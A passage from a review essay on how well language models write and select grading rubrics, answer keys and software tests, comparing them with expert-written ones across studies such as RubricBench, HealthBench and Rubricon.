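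The two studies' results differ most for the judges that had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2 per cent in the first and 56.1 per cent in the second, although it received almost the same instructions. Neither study explains the difference, which may come from some unreported detail of the set-up. This makes it hard to tell whether self-written criteria are better than none on these pairs. It does not affect the rubric gap, which is calculated without these scores.

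Self-written criteria clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs. Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Its average accuracy fell from 87.0 per cent without a rubric to 78.5 per cent with its own. On the ordinary conversations in RewardBench, accuracy fell from 96.1 to 80.7 per cent. The few categories that improved included precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 67.5 to 70.2 per cent. A request for exactly five bullet points already contains its criterion, so the model has little to work out.

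Sun and colleagues suggest that a judge's overall impression is already accurate on most ordinary pairs, and that a generic rubric overrides it without improving on it. They made this more likely by instructing the judge to use only the rubric. A judge that noticed a serious mistake would have had to ignore it if no criterion covered it. These benchmarks have no human-written rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would also have done worse than the judge's unaided impression.

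The poor showing of self-written criteria fits the DeepSeek researchers' preliminary test from 2025, in which principles that models wrote for themselves barely helped.

### Are human rubrics a fair standard?

The recall figures are calculated as if the human rubric were right and complete. Sun and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8 per cent on RubricBench using criteria that their system had collected from preference pairs, and almost the same using the human rubrics. But the two sets of criteria led to different verdicts on 307 pairs, and each was right on about half of them.

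Flaws in the human rubrics caused some of these disagreements. For one request for light fiction, the verdict depended on whether the answer named a particular breakfast dish. When another user wanted a short, polite email, the human rubric rewarded a longer reply that raised topics the user had not mentioned.

The wording of a criterion may also matter. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple predictor forecast the judges' verdicts better than chance from the text of the rubrics alone. One harmless explanation is that most answers fail demanding criteria. The study does not establish the cause, but its result is a reason to test human-written rubrics before treating them as a standard.

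It would help to know how well one expert's rubric matches another's, because a model that finds 50 per cent of an expert's criteria is doing rather well if a second expert would find only 60 per cent. The best-known agreement figure comes from *PRBench* (2025), a collection of difficult questions in finance and law, which reports 93.9 per cent agreement between experts on whether its rubrics are valid. But these experts were looking at criteria that someone had already written, so the figure measures recognition. Two experts could approve each other's rubrics in full after writing quite different ones. The annotators of RubricBench did write independent drafts, but Zhang and colleagues report agreement only for the matching of criteria, not between the drafts.

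Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) viewed model-written criteria more favourably in *Learning to Judge*. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, to write criteria for four kinds of text: chat replies, answers to instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. Each model wrote five to eight criteria for a typical task. When the models saw only a task description, 67 to 92 per cent of their distinct criteria corresponded to a human one, depending on the model. In RubricBench, most model-written criteria had no human counterpart.

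The two results are compatible because they concern criteria of very different breadth. Siro and colleagues studied what makes a good news summary in general, and the human criteria were qualities such as coherence, fluency and relevance, which a model can learn from many textbooks and style guides. RubricBench requires working out what a particular request needs, which is harder.

Siro and colleagues also tested whether models could apply the criteria, by having different models score the same texts using criteria that Llama had written. They measured agreement between the models on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 for chat replies, but below 0.2 for biomedical summaries, even on familiar criteria such as accuracy and relevance. Sharing a criterion helps little if the models understand it differently, or if none of them knows enough biology to apply it.

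They conclude that models apply their own criteria more consistently than human ones, but their figures are mixed. On chat replies, each model scored the same texts with and without examples in its instructions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.89 when the model used its own criteria, and at 0.89 to 0.95 when it used human criteria. On news summaries, most of the models were more consistent with their own criteria. Consistency also matters less than accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

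### People revise their criteria too

People need criteria to grade answers, but they often find out what those criteria should be while grading. Researchers call this "criteria drift". *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) gives two examples from a study of a scoring tool. One participant was using blood loss as a criterion and added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for children. Another added criteria for grammar and for a strong opening after reading essays in which these seemed to matter. In *iRULER* (2026), people who tried their own rubrics on writing samples found logical flaws in the rubrics and made the descriptions more precise.

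These people recognised a good criterion once a case brought it to mind, although they had not produced it beforehand. The difference between recognising and producing criteria is therefore not unique to language models. So a rubric written before anyone has seen an answer, as in RubricBench, may omit things its author would care about.

Revising criteria after seeing the outputs has its own risks. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria that experts, ordinary users and a language model wrote before and after seeing the outputs. Some themes became less common afterwards, perhaps because the outputs had narrowed people's attention. For both the people and the model, the study leaves open how much of the change reflects a better understanding of the task and how much is a reaction to those particular outputs.

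The comparison in RubricBench is also uneven, because each human rubric had two writers, a reviewer and several rounds of checks, while the model usually writes its rubric in one go. It would be fairer to compare the model with one person working alone. Still, extra samples and revisions did not close the gap, which suggests that more effort of the same kind would not have either. The human rubrics also led both people and models to the preferred answer far more often, which is a more important test than whether another expert would have written the same list.

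### Health questions

Medicine is a harder test, because the missing criteria may require expert knowledge. OpenAI's HealthBench contains health conversations with physician-written rubrics that give points for good advice and subtract points for bad. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had the small open model Qwen3-14B write rubrics for 300 of these conversations from the prompt alone, without any training for the task. By a loose automatic measure of similarity, 56 per cent of the physicians' criteria had no match in the model's rubrics, and 56 per cent of the model's criteria had no match in the physicians' rubrics.

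In one conversation, a woman is in labour at a small rural health post without a surgical unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric covers working with the staff to arrange transport and what can help in the meantime, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. The model's rubric sensibly covers urgency, warning signs and a transfer to hospital, but includes little that she could do while waiting.

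Some of the points in this model-written rubric also have the wrong sign. A judge adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, so negative points should go to faults. The model instead gave negative points to five criteria that describe good behaviour, such as not playing down the urgency. An ideal answer would earn 17 points from the other criteria, lose 17 for meeting these five, and score zero.

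If the model often made this error, that would explain why answers by physicians scored an average of 0.37 with the physicians' rubrics but −0.04 with the model's. Adding a few unrelated example rubrics to the prompt raised the second figure to 0.40, probably by showing the model how the points work. But most of the disagreement over how to rank the answers remained. The rank correlation between the scores from the two kinds of rubric rose only from 0.43 to 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

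The physicians' rubric has a flaw too. One criterion awards 7 points for suggesting "light pressure" in a prolonged labour, and another deducts 10 for suggesting light pressure on the abdomen. A judge could easily apply both to the same sentence.

Larger models have similar trouble in several fields. *GenRubric* (2026) used 700 prompts with expert rubrics from health, finance, law and research, and had eight models answer each one. Rubrics written by Qwen3.5-397B, without special training, gave rankings of the answers that agreed only weakly with those from the experts' rubrics.

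Skalnes, Price and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026 in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They argue that comparing lists of criteria is unreliable because the result depends so much on what counts as a match. They scored model-written rubrics from 0 to 1, combining recall with the share of matched criteria. The same rubrics scored about 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, but as little as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to follow logically from the other.

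Their alternative is to change an answer and see whether both rubrics notice. They took answers to 105 HealthBench questions from GPT-5.6-Terra and had the same model edit each answer, with as few changes as possible, until it met every criterion in a model-written rubric. Then they scored the edited answer with the physicians' rubric:

transfer = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria not met before

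If an answer fails nine of the physicians' criteria and the edit fixes one without breaking any others, the transfer is 1/9, or 11 per cent. That was the overall result for rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the best of the three rubric writers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the transfer was not reliably different from zero. An answer could therefore meet every criterion these two models wrote and be no better by the physicians' standard.

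Making the answers worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited its answers to fail every model-written criterion, they also failed 55 to 70 per cent of the physicians' criteria that they had previously met. Skalnes and colleagues found the same asymmetry with most of the other models they used to write and edit the answers, though not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of rubric overlap mainly on criteria that good answers already meet. Nearly every rubric for the woman in labour would include getting her to a hospital, and nearly every competent answer would mention it. The rubrics differ in their other criteria. When Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to meet one failed criterion at a time, 82 to 87 per cent of the model-written criteria made no difference to the score on the physicians' rubric.

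In the reverse test, answers that met all of the physicians' criteria did not reliably meet more of the model-written ones either, except for a small gain on the rubrics by Qwen. The experiment therefore shows that the two sets of criteria favour different improvements, and deciding which are better takes medical judgement. For a developer who trusts the physicians, a model-written rubric can detect when answers get much worse, but is a poor guide to improving good answers.

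## Why can a model apply a standard and yet fail to write it out in full?

RubricBench's recall figures of 26 to 54 per cent are hard to interpret, because the human rubrics may be incomplete too. Chen and colleagues, who distinguish executing a standard from authoring one, avoid this problem with standards so simple that a computer can find everything that meets them. In one task, they show a model fifteen words and ask it to list those that contain a double letter. They also ask the same model a yes-or-no question about each word separately.

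When models had to reply without reasoning first, their answers were much better than the lists of criteria they wrote. When they could reason first, the difference almost disappeared on this task, but not on harder ones.

### One score for judging and listing

The acceptable set, S*, contains every candidate that meets the standard. A membership test takes one candidate x and returns a yes or a no:

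m(x) = 1 if x is in S*, and 0 if it is not

The authored set, Ŝ, is the one that the model writes, and it should be identical to S*. Chen and colleagues score it with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × |Ŝ ∩ S*| / (|Ŝ| + |S*|)

The vertical bars stand for the number of members, and Ŝ ∩ S* contains the members that the two sets share. A perfect list scores 1 and a list with no correct members scores 0.

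Suppose six of the fifteen words have a double letter: "balloon", "coffee", "ladder", "mirror", "pepper" and "summer". The model lists "balloon", "coffee", "ladder" and "planet", so it has three words right and one wrong, and it has left out three. Its score is

F1 = 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6

Three quarters of its words are correct (its precision), but it includes only half of the acceptable words (its recall). F1 is low if either precision or recall is low.

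The yes-or-no answers get the same kind of score, because the words the model accepts also form a set. If it accepts five of the six correct words and also "planet", its F1 is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6), or 0.83. The gap between judging and authoring in this example is 0.23.

### Four tasks that no model has to grade

Chen and colleagues chose four kinds of task that they could mark without a language model. Using a model to mark the lists would have made the study depend on the ability they were trying to measure.

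The word task has 240 lists of fifteen words and four rules, such as "contains a double letter" and "has eight or more letters". The number task works the same way, with rules such as "is even" and "is prime". A few lines of code can find every correct answer to both. The model is given all the candidates, so it doesn't have to recall any.

The programming task uses two collections of short problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A model either judges whether a program is correct or writes tests that should accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. Running the programs against an established set of tests shows which are correct.

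In the synonym task, a model lists every word with a given meaning, and WordNet, a large dictionary database, supplies the answer key. WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so a model can lose marks for a correct word. Chen and colleagues base their comparison mainly on the word and number tasks, where this cannot happen.

### The gap between judging and listing

The table gives F1 scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

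| Model size | Listing words | Judging words | Listing numbers | Judging numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.660 | 0.936 |
| 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.699 | 1.000 |
| 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.978 |
| 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 1.000 |

Larger models were better at both judging and listing, but they remained worse at listing. In the number task, an especially clear case, the 72B model judged the numbers perfectly and still could not list them reliably, so its listing mistakes cannot come from not knowing which numbers are even or prime.

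The size of the gap depends on the model. On the word task, it was between 0.13 and 0.19 for two Llama models and 0.04 for Mistral-7B. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.26 on words and 0.04 on numbers, while Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of 0.08 on words and 0.14 on numbers.

A model that writes a list must choose each word and decide when to stop, but nothing makes it consider the words it leaves out. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by having the models write "yes" or "no" beside every word in a single answer. The 72B model then scored 0.714, almost the same as when it judged each word separately. Smaller models gained less from this format, and the smallest also had trouble copying. In one version of the listing task, 42 per cent of the words the 3B model wrote were not among the fifteen it had seen.

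Another possible explanation is that training models to give short answers makes them stop too early. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same prompt before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and the scores were almost equal, at 0.384 and 0.382. The version without that training wrote 8.5 words on average when only 4.9 were correct, so it was not stopping too early.

### Asking for the rule

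In a further test, Chen and colleagues asked for the rule instead of a list of acceptable words. The model had to write a short Python function that returns "true" for every acceptable word, and a computer ran the function on the fifteen words. The 3B, 7B and 14B models scored 0.999, 0.978 and 0.999, which is better than their yes-or-no judgements. So the 3B model, whose lists scored 0.259, could express the standard almost perfectly.

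This shows that the fault lies in writing out the members. It does not show that a model can work out a standard for itself, because the prompt already contained the rule and the model only had to translate it into code.

The result also depends on how well the model carries out the rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a test that asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to assume that they were, read from left to right and change its answer at the first counterexample. These instructions improved accuracy on short and medium sequences, but it still collapsed on long ones.

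Reasoning gives a model another way to apply a rule, since it can check the words one by one before it writes the list. When Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on, GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 0.673 to 0.976, and its gap fell from 0.259 to 0.008. The gap for Opus 4.8 fell from 0.080 to 0.035. The large gaps in the table therefore describe models that answer without reasoning first. Answer keys are still commonly produced in bulk this way, but for simple lists, turning reasoning on is an easy way to avoid the weakness.

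### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming problems rarely come with a rule that a model can copy, so the model has to work out what a correct program should do from a description and a few examples. On HumanEval+, the Qwen2.5 models judged programs with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, but the tests they wrote accepted only 19 to 42 per cent of the correct programs. The tests also rejected at least 94 per cent of the wrong programs, but this is weak evidence that the tests are good, because tests that reject nearly everything would do the same.

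Most of the faulty tests required something that the description did not. For example, one problem asks for a program that separates groups of brackets, and its description does not mention badly formed input. The 14B model wrote a test that requires the program to report a particular error for such input. The official solution does not report that error, so it failed the test. Of the 164 sets of tests that the 14B model wrote, 115 ran properly but rejected the official solution, either because they added a requirement like this one or because they expected the wrong result. Another 15 crashed, and only 34 accepted the official solution.

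Reasoning helped less reliably here. On 80 of the problems, it reduced Opus 4.8's gap from 0.274 to 0.096. GPT-5.1's gap rose from 0.309 to 0.441, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that reasoning made its tests worse.

Chen and colleagues also discuss a study by Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis that found the opposite, with models better at writing checks for software than at telling which checks were correct. That study differed from the newer one in asking models to write a single check, which is easier than writing a complete standard, and to judge checks rather than programs.

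### Why omissions escape review

Chen and colleagues argue that reviewing a standard before anyone uses it works much better against wrong inclusions than against omissions, even if the reviewer never misjudges a candidate criterion.

Suppose a perfect reviewer receives the list "balloon, coffee, ladder, planet" without the fifteen words it came from. The reviewer can check each entry and will strike out "planet". To notice that "pepper" is missing, the reviewer first has to think of "pepper", which the writer of the list failed to do. Checking the entries cannot show that the list is complete, because the list would look the same whether or not "pepper" belonged in the acceptable set. Knowing that there should be six words would help, but the reviewer would still have to find the missing ones.

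If reviewers mostly remove entries, repeated review makes a list more accurate without making it more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that had produced 43,227 school test questions. Over successive rounds of review, wrong entries in the answer keys became less common and omissions more common. An automated evaluator found 316 omissions and 33 wrong entries in the keys. That ratio is a rough indication at best, because the evaluator confirmed only a quarter of its earlier fail verdicts when it marked the same open questions again.

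In a controlled experiment, researchers added two wrong words to lists of synonyms or removed two right ones, then had models review the lists. The 7B and 14B Qwen models caught 71 to 86 per cent of the wrong words but restored only 10 to 15 per cent of the missing ones. The 72B model restored 37.5 per cent, but also proposed more than five unnecessary words for each list that was already complete.

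A reviewer that always suggests additions will sometimes suggest the right one. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often GPT-5.1 made the same kind of change to a correct list, and subtracted this false-alarm rate from its detection rate. The figures are in per cent.

| Task and error | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, wrong entry | 94.3 | 64.0 | 30.3 |
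| Words, omission | 63.6 | 54.4 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms, wrong entry | 85.8 | 65.4 | 20.4 |
| Synonyms, omission | 56.9 | 84.2 | −27.3 |

GPT-5.1 seems to find most of the omissions in the word task, but it proposed additions to complete lists nearly as often. The 9.2-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The negative figure for synonyms probably understates GPT-5.1's performance, since some of its "unnecessary" words may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

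The result for the word task is more surprising than the argument about the perfect reviewer would suggest. That argument explains why omissions are hard to find without a list of candidates, but GPT-5.1 had such a list. It could see all fifteen words and the rule, so it could have found every omission by checking each word in turn.

### Missing lines, facts and steps

Other researchers have found the same weakness even when models had the complete original to compare. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The best model had an average F1 of 0.71. Three of the models also had to find lines inserted into poems. They scored about 0.99 on this, but between 0.30 and 0.74 on finding deleted lines. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would have stood out in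 a poem, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference.

Fu and colleagues suspect that language models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism that connects the word a model is processing to other words in the text. A deleted line leaves no words to connect to. When they put a marker in place of each deletion, scores rose by about 36 per cent on average. Nobody can mark the gaps in a new rubric this way without already knowing where they are.

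Some doctors use software that turns a recorded consultation into a written note, and a second model may check the note against the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made pairs of notes that differed in one fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. Across eight versions of the check, that model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the flaw was a false or added fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when the flaw was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

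Rewording the instructions or asking the judge eight times made little difference. Reasoning raised one judge's result on omissions from 57 to 67 per cent. The result was 79 per cent when a model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note contained each one. An ordinary judge that was given the list but still returned one overall score reached only 63 per cent, so most of the benefit came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Omissions remained hard to catch in single notes, with no complete version for comparison. The most sensitive usable method found 37 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the complete ones.

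People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Reviewing messages is a different task, so this is only weak evidence that a reviewer who knows what a message should contain can notice what is missing.

Judges also overlook gaps in reasoning. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, removed a necessary step from worked solutions to school mathematics problems and asked four small and medium-sized models whether the answer followed. They accepted 78 to 99 per cent of these solutions. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, objected to 29 per cent of solutions containing an invented fact, but to only 5 per cent of those with a missing step. Accepting an incomplete solution can be reasonable, because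 the question was whether the answer followed and a reader can sometimes supply the missing step. The judges' insensitivity to missing steps is therefore not quite the same as accepting bad reasoning.

### When the list decides the reward

An incomplete answer key can also affect a model that learns from it. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of Qwen2.5-3B models that differed only in the answer key used to reward them. One key was exact, and Qwen2.5-14B had written the other. The models had to name a number that met a condition, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5.

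The model-written key contained 93 per cent of the acceptable numbers and very few wrong ones. Accuracy was 88.8 per cent before training, 95.3 per cent after training with this key and 97.2 per cent after training with the exact key, an average difference of 1.9 points between the two keys. The exact key gave the better result in all six pairs of runs, though in one pair by only about a tenth of a point.

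On the synonym task, the model-written key contained 51 per cent of the words in WordNet and many words that WordNet did not include. Training with this key produced 72.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.1 per cent for a key taken from WordNet. The 18.5-point gap overstates the harm, because the final answers were also marked against WordNet, which favoured the model trained on it. Training on the model-written key also lowered the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 74.0 to 70.1 per cent by the same measure.

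Omissions from the key were probably not the main cause of the damage. Before training, the key would have left about 11 per cent of the 3B model's correct synonyms unrewarded, but 26 per cent of the answers it rewarded were wrong by WordNet's standard. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training would drive out correct answers missing from the key and make the model's answers less varied than training on WordNet's key would. Neither happened. This may be because the model needs only one acceptable word and can do well without the missing ones.

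### Checking a standard against a correct answer

Chen and colleagues had models try to fix their own lists by writing ten for each item, combining them and judging every entry. The final lists were generally no better than a single attempt. The combined lists still contained at most 55 per cent of the acceptable members, and the judging removed too few of the wrong ones.

Information from outside the model helped a lot. For the programming problems, Chen and colleagues discarded any set of tests that rejected a program they knew to be correct. The remaining tests written by the Qwen2.5 models rejected only 1 to 5 per cent of other correct programs, compared with 58 to 81 per cent before this filtering, but only 20 to 39 per cent of the sets passed.

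They could repair many of the other sets by running the correct program on each test and replacing the model's expected result with the real one. This raised the share of usable sets from 21 to 69 per cent for the 14B model, and the repaired tests still caught about 95 per cent of wrong programs. The model had therefore chosen useful things to test but was often wrong about the correct result. The sets that could not be repaired contained requirements that were not in the description, such as a particular error message.

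Both methods require a correct program, which is often what a developer is trying to obtain. The results also look better when the programs resemble the one used for checking. The 14B model's repaired tests wrongly rejected 7.5 per cent of correct programs by other model families, about twice as many as before.

### From lists to principles

An answer needs to match only one entry in a list of acceptable words, so a missing word makes the standard too strict and a good answer may fail. A rubric is also a list, but an answer should normally meet every important criterion in it, so a missing criterion, such as rest breaks in the walking-tour rubric, makes the standard too lenient.

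Rubrics are closer to software tests in this respect, because each test adds a requirement. Model-written rubrics in RubricBench also contained invented requirements, but they left out many human criteria, whereas the repaired software tests caught nearly all the wrong programs. Models seem better at identifying what can go wrong in a short program than what matters to a particular user, perhaps because programming problems are more alike.

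Compact rules mostly can't solve this problem for principles. "The tour should suit elderly visitors" is short enough, but no computer can run it on an itinerary, and a model that reasons about it has no list of fifteen possible criteria to go through. The synonym task is the closest of the four to this, because the model has to think of the candidates itself. Even the 72B model found only 58 per cent of WordNet's words, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether reasoning would help. The method that worked for medical notes has the same problem, because a request for a tour, unlike a transcript, doesn't contain the points to check.

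Inferring a rule from examples and then stating it is closer to writing a principle than translating a given rule into code is, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether models can do it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) does, using text games in which players have to work out hidden rules. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the rank correlation was weaker than in people (0.54 versus 0.85). Some models may have succeeded by recalling similar examples without working out any rule. People are not always good at stating rules either. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which people sorted objects by a rule they had inferred. Their descriptions were generally much less specific than the rule they seemed to be using.

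Checking against a known answer may carry over more easily, but it would need both an excellent answer and a poor one. A rubric that fails an excellent tour probably makes an unnecessary demand, just as a faulty test rejects a correct program. But an excellent tour will pass a rubric that omits rest breaks, so finding that omission takes a poor tour, like the castle one. If that tour earns full marks, the rubric must be missing something, though someone still has to work out what.

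## Can models pick the good criteria out of a longer list?

A model that leaves rest breaks out of one rubric may include them in another, especially if it approaches the request differently. A developer could therefore have the model write far more criteria than a rubric needs and then keep the best. This requires the model to recognise which criteria are best, an ability that many studies assume but few test.

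### Finding criteria and then losing them

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) measured the two steps separately in *The Coverage Selection Gap*. Their tasks come from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a company buys another company or signs a large contract. In one task, a model receives eight documents, including a draft contract and internal emails, and must write a memo for a purchasing committee. The experts' rubric for this memo has 73 criteria, including one that requires the summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million.

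GPT-5.6-Sol wrote candidate criteria from the instruction and the documents in five ways. It wrote freely in four separate runs, went through the contract provisions one at a time, followed names and other items from document to document, and checked whether the memo would need to reflect each stated fact. Finally, it returned to existing criteria to restore missing details such as dates and amounts. The resulting pools for the four test tasks each held 336 to 478 criteria.

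On average, the pools covered 87.6 per cent of the experts' criteria. Several hundred criteria are too many for a usable rubric, so the researchers ranked them without looking at the experts' rubric. The top 60, about as many as the experts had written, covered only 34.9 per cent.

The researchers then made a second list with the experts' rubric in hand, adding at each step the candidate that covered the most remaining expert criteria. The coverage-selection gap for a list of k criteria is the difference between the two lists:

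gap(k) = coverage of k criteria chosen with the experts' rubric − coverage of the top k ranked without it

The table gives coverage in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Criteria kept | Ranked without the experts' rubric | Chosen with it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 24.3 | 81.6 | 57.3 |
| 60 | 34.9 | 87.6 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 53.1 | 87.6 | 34.5 |
| 200 | 72.2 | 87.6 | 15.4 |

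How the model searched for criteria affected coverage more than how many it wrote. Going through the provisions added 10 points of coverage, following items across documents added 9, and starting from stated facts added 6. A model that works through a contract clause by clause has to consider points it would otherwise miss. Writing more criteria along the existing lines added at most 1.5 points, and it lowered the F1 score by up to 7 points because most of the extra criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubric. Similarly, in the RubricBench experiment, sampling more rubrics did not improve the verdicts.

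Here the model wrote most of the good criteria, but the ranking did not pick them out. This differs from the usual account, in which models recognise good criteria but fail to write them.

### What the ranking measured

No language model made that ranking, however. The researchers used a small program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then scored each criterion by repetition:

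score(c) = average similarity between c and the five criteria most similar to it

A criterion scores highly if the pool contains several near-copies of it. Suppose a pool for the walking tour has four wordings of a check for historical accuracy, three of a check for opening times, and one check each for rest breaks and an accessible route. If there is room for three criteria, this method picks three wordings of the accuracy check, which cover only one of the four requirements when a sensible choice would cover three.

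Repetition gives some information about which criteria are good. A criterion that matched the experts' rubric outranked one that did not about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. But Karkehabadi and colleagues note that a list of individually good criteria can cover very little if they all concern the same thing, and suggest choosing criteria jointly. They do not report how much 60 criteria drawn at random would have covered, so it is unclear whether the ranking improved coverage.

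Another of their results suggests that the model selects criteria much better than a count of near-copies does. When GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a single rubric from the same documents, and so had to choose what to include, it covered 78.2 per cent of the experts' criteria, averaged over the three types of task. The researchers do not report the length of that rubric, but the ranked list covered less even with 200 criteria.

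The 87.6 per cent may also be too high. GPT-5.6-Sol decided which criteria matched, and no person checked its decisions. The 30 criteria chosen with the experts' rubric covered about 50 expert criteria on average, so one candidate often counted as a match for two or more. Either many candidates were broad or the matching was lenient. Coverage was 76.3 per cent on one development task with stricter matching. The gap appeared on all four test tasks, but four tasks from one field are weak evidence for a general claim about where rubric writing goes wrong.

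### Choosing by results

Researchers can also select criteria by seeing how real answers fare on them. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect answers to a prompt from a strong model and a weak one, have a judge check every answer against each criterion, and compare the pass rates:

edge(c) = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

A criterion requiring rest breaks has an edge of 0.6 if 80 per cent of the strong model's tours include them and 20 per cent of the weak model's tours do. A check for opening times that nearly every tour passes has an edge close to zero. A criterion requiring ten sights has a negative edge if the weak model's tours meet it more often, and it probably rewards the wrong thing.

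In their experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote five draft rubrics for each task, and the system kept the draft with the highest average edge. GPT-5.1 also wrote the strong answers, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the weak ones. The researchers then ranked answers from eight other models or model settings, first with the finished rubric and then with one written by experts. The tasks covered professional work, health and everyday matters such as shopping. The table shows the average rank correlation between the two rankings and the average number of criteria.

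| Rubric | Rank correlation | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average single draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| + criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| + explicit requirements of the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| + faults found in deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| + omissions found in answers that meet the rubric | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |
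| After a second round of additions and removals | 0.428 | 32.3 |

Choosing the best draft made almost no difference. Five drafts by one model for one prompt may be too alike for the choice to matter. The edge is also a crude guide, since it measures what separates GPT-5.1 from a much weaker model, while the experts' rubrics had to distinguish between answers that came mostly from strong models.

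The largest gain within the first round came from finding new criteria. The model writes a deliberately bad answer with faults that the current rubric might miss. A reviewer, shown only the task and this answer, lists the answer's faults. The model then writes a new criterion for any fault the rubric does not cover.

Combining all the criteria from the five drafts into one rubric, duplicates included, raised the correlation to 0.402, even though the rubric then had 103 criteria on average. When a model instead picked out criteria from the rejected drafts that the chosen one lacked, the correlation did not improve. The rejected drafts may have held valuable criteria that the model failed to pick, or the large rubric may have done better for another reason. One possible reason is that a criterion found in all five drafts counts five times, which gives more weight to whatever the drafts agree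 on.

The full method reached 0.428, and the best competing method reached 0.393. Its rubrics also worked better as rewards. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained on them scored 0.739 on physicians' rubrics for new health questions, while one trained on the competitor's rubrics scored 0.708. On RubricBench, the answer people preferred scored higher in only 59.8 per cent of the pairs where the scores differed clearly. Tkachenko and colleagues gave the rubric writer examples of strong answers and, for some tasks, expert-written material, so these rubrics were not answer-blind.

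Other filters also rely on results. *Prosa* (2026), a test built from real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, dropped 34.9 per cent of its 12,920 generated criteria. Its filters removed any criterion that all 16 tested models passed or all failed, any whose verdict changed when the judge repeated the check, and any that the two best models failed and the worst one passed. The last filter is somewhat circular, because the models are ranked by their results on the criteria.

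*CalibratedRubric* (2026) keeps the criteria on which several judges tend to give the same verdict. On one benchmark, this raised agreement with human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743 but reduced coverage. The criteria that judges can apply consistently are not necessarily the ones that matter. Judges can also make the same mistakes. On the same benchmark, they passed answers on 56 to 63 per cent of checks, while people passed them on 47 per cent. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewording rubrics to make them clearer made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

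### Asking a model which criteria are good

Few experiments have a model directly judge the quality of criteria, apart from the test in *Rubrics on Trial*, which plants a harmful criterion in a sound rubric. The results are mixed, partly because the tasks differ.

Models are fairly good at deciding which ready-made criteria apply to a case. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed physicians' rubrics from HealthBench into 29 general criteria, such as not inventing clinical information. A model rated each criterion's relevance to a conversation from 1 to 5, and the system kept those above a threshold. Its choices agreed with the physicians' rubrics 83 per cent of the time, with little variation between four models. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the system kept an average of 11.5 of the 29 criteria. If the physicians' rubrics used about as many,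 a model that rejected every criterion would agree about 60 per cent of the time.

The selection was still useful. When GPT-5 received the selected criteria along with the question, its answers scored 0.597 on the physicians' rubrics, compared with 0.486 when it received all 29. The selected criteria did better in all 15 such comparisons. But Yang and colleagues had derived every criterion from physicians' work, so the model only had to leave out irrelevant criteria, such as rules for formatting a medical record when someone asks about a diagnosis, and did not have to reject plausible but harmful ones.

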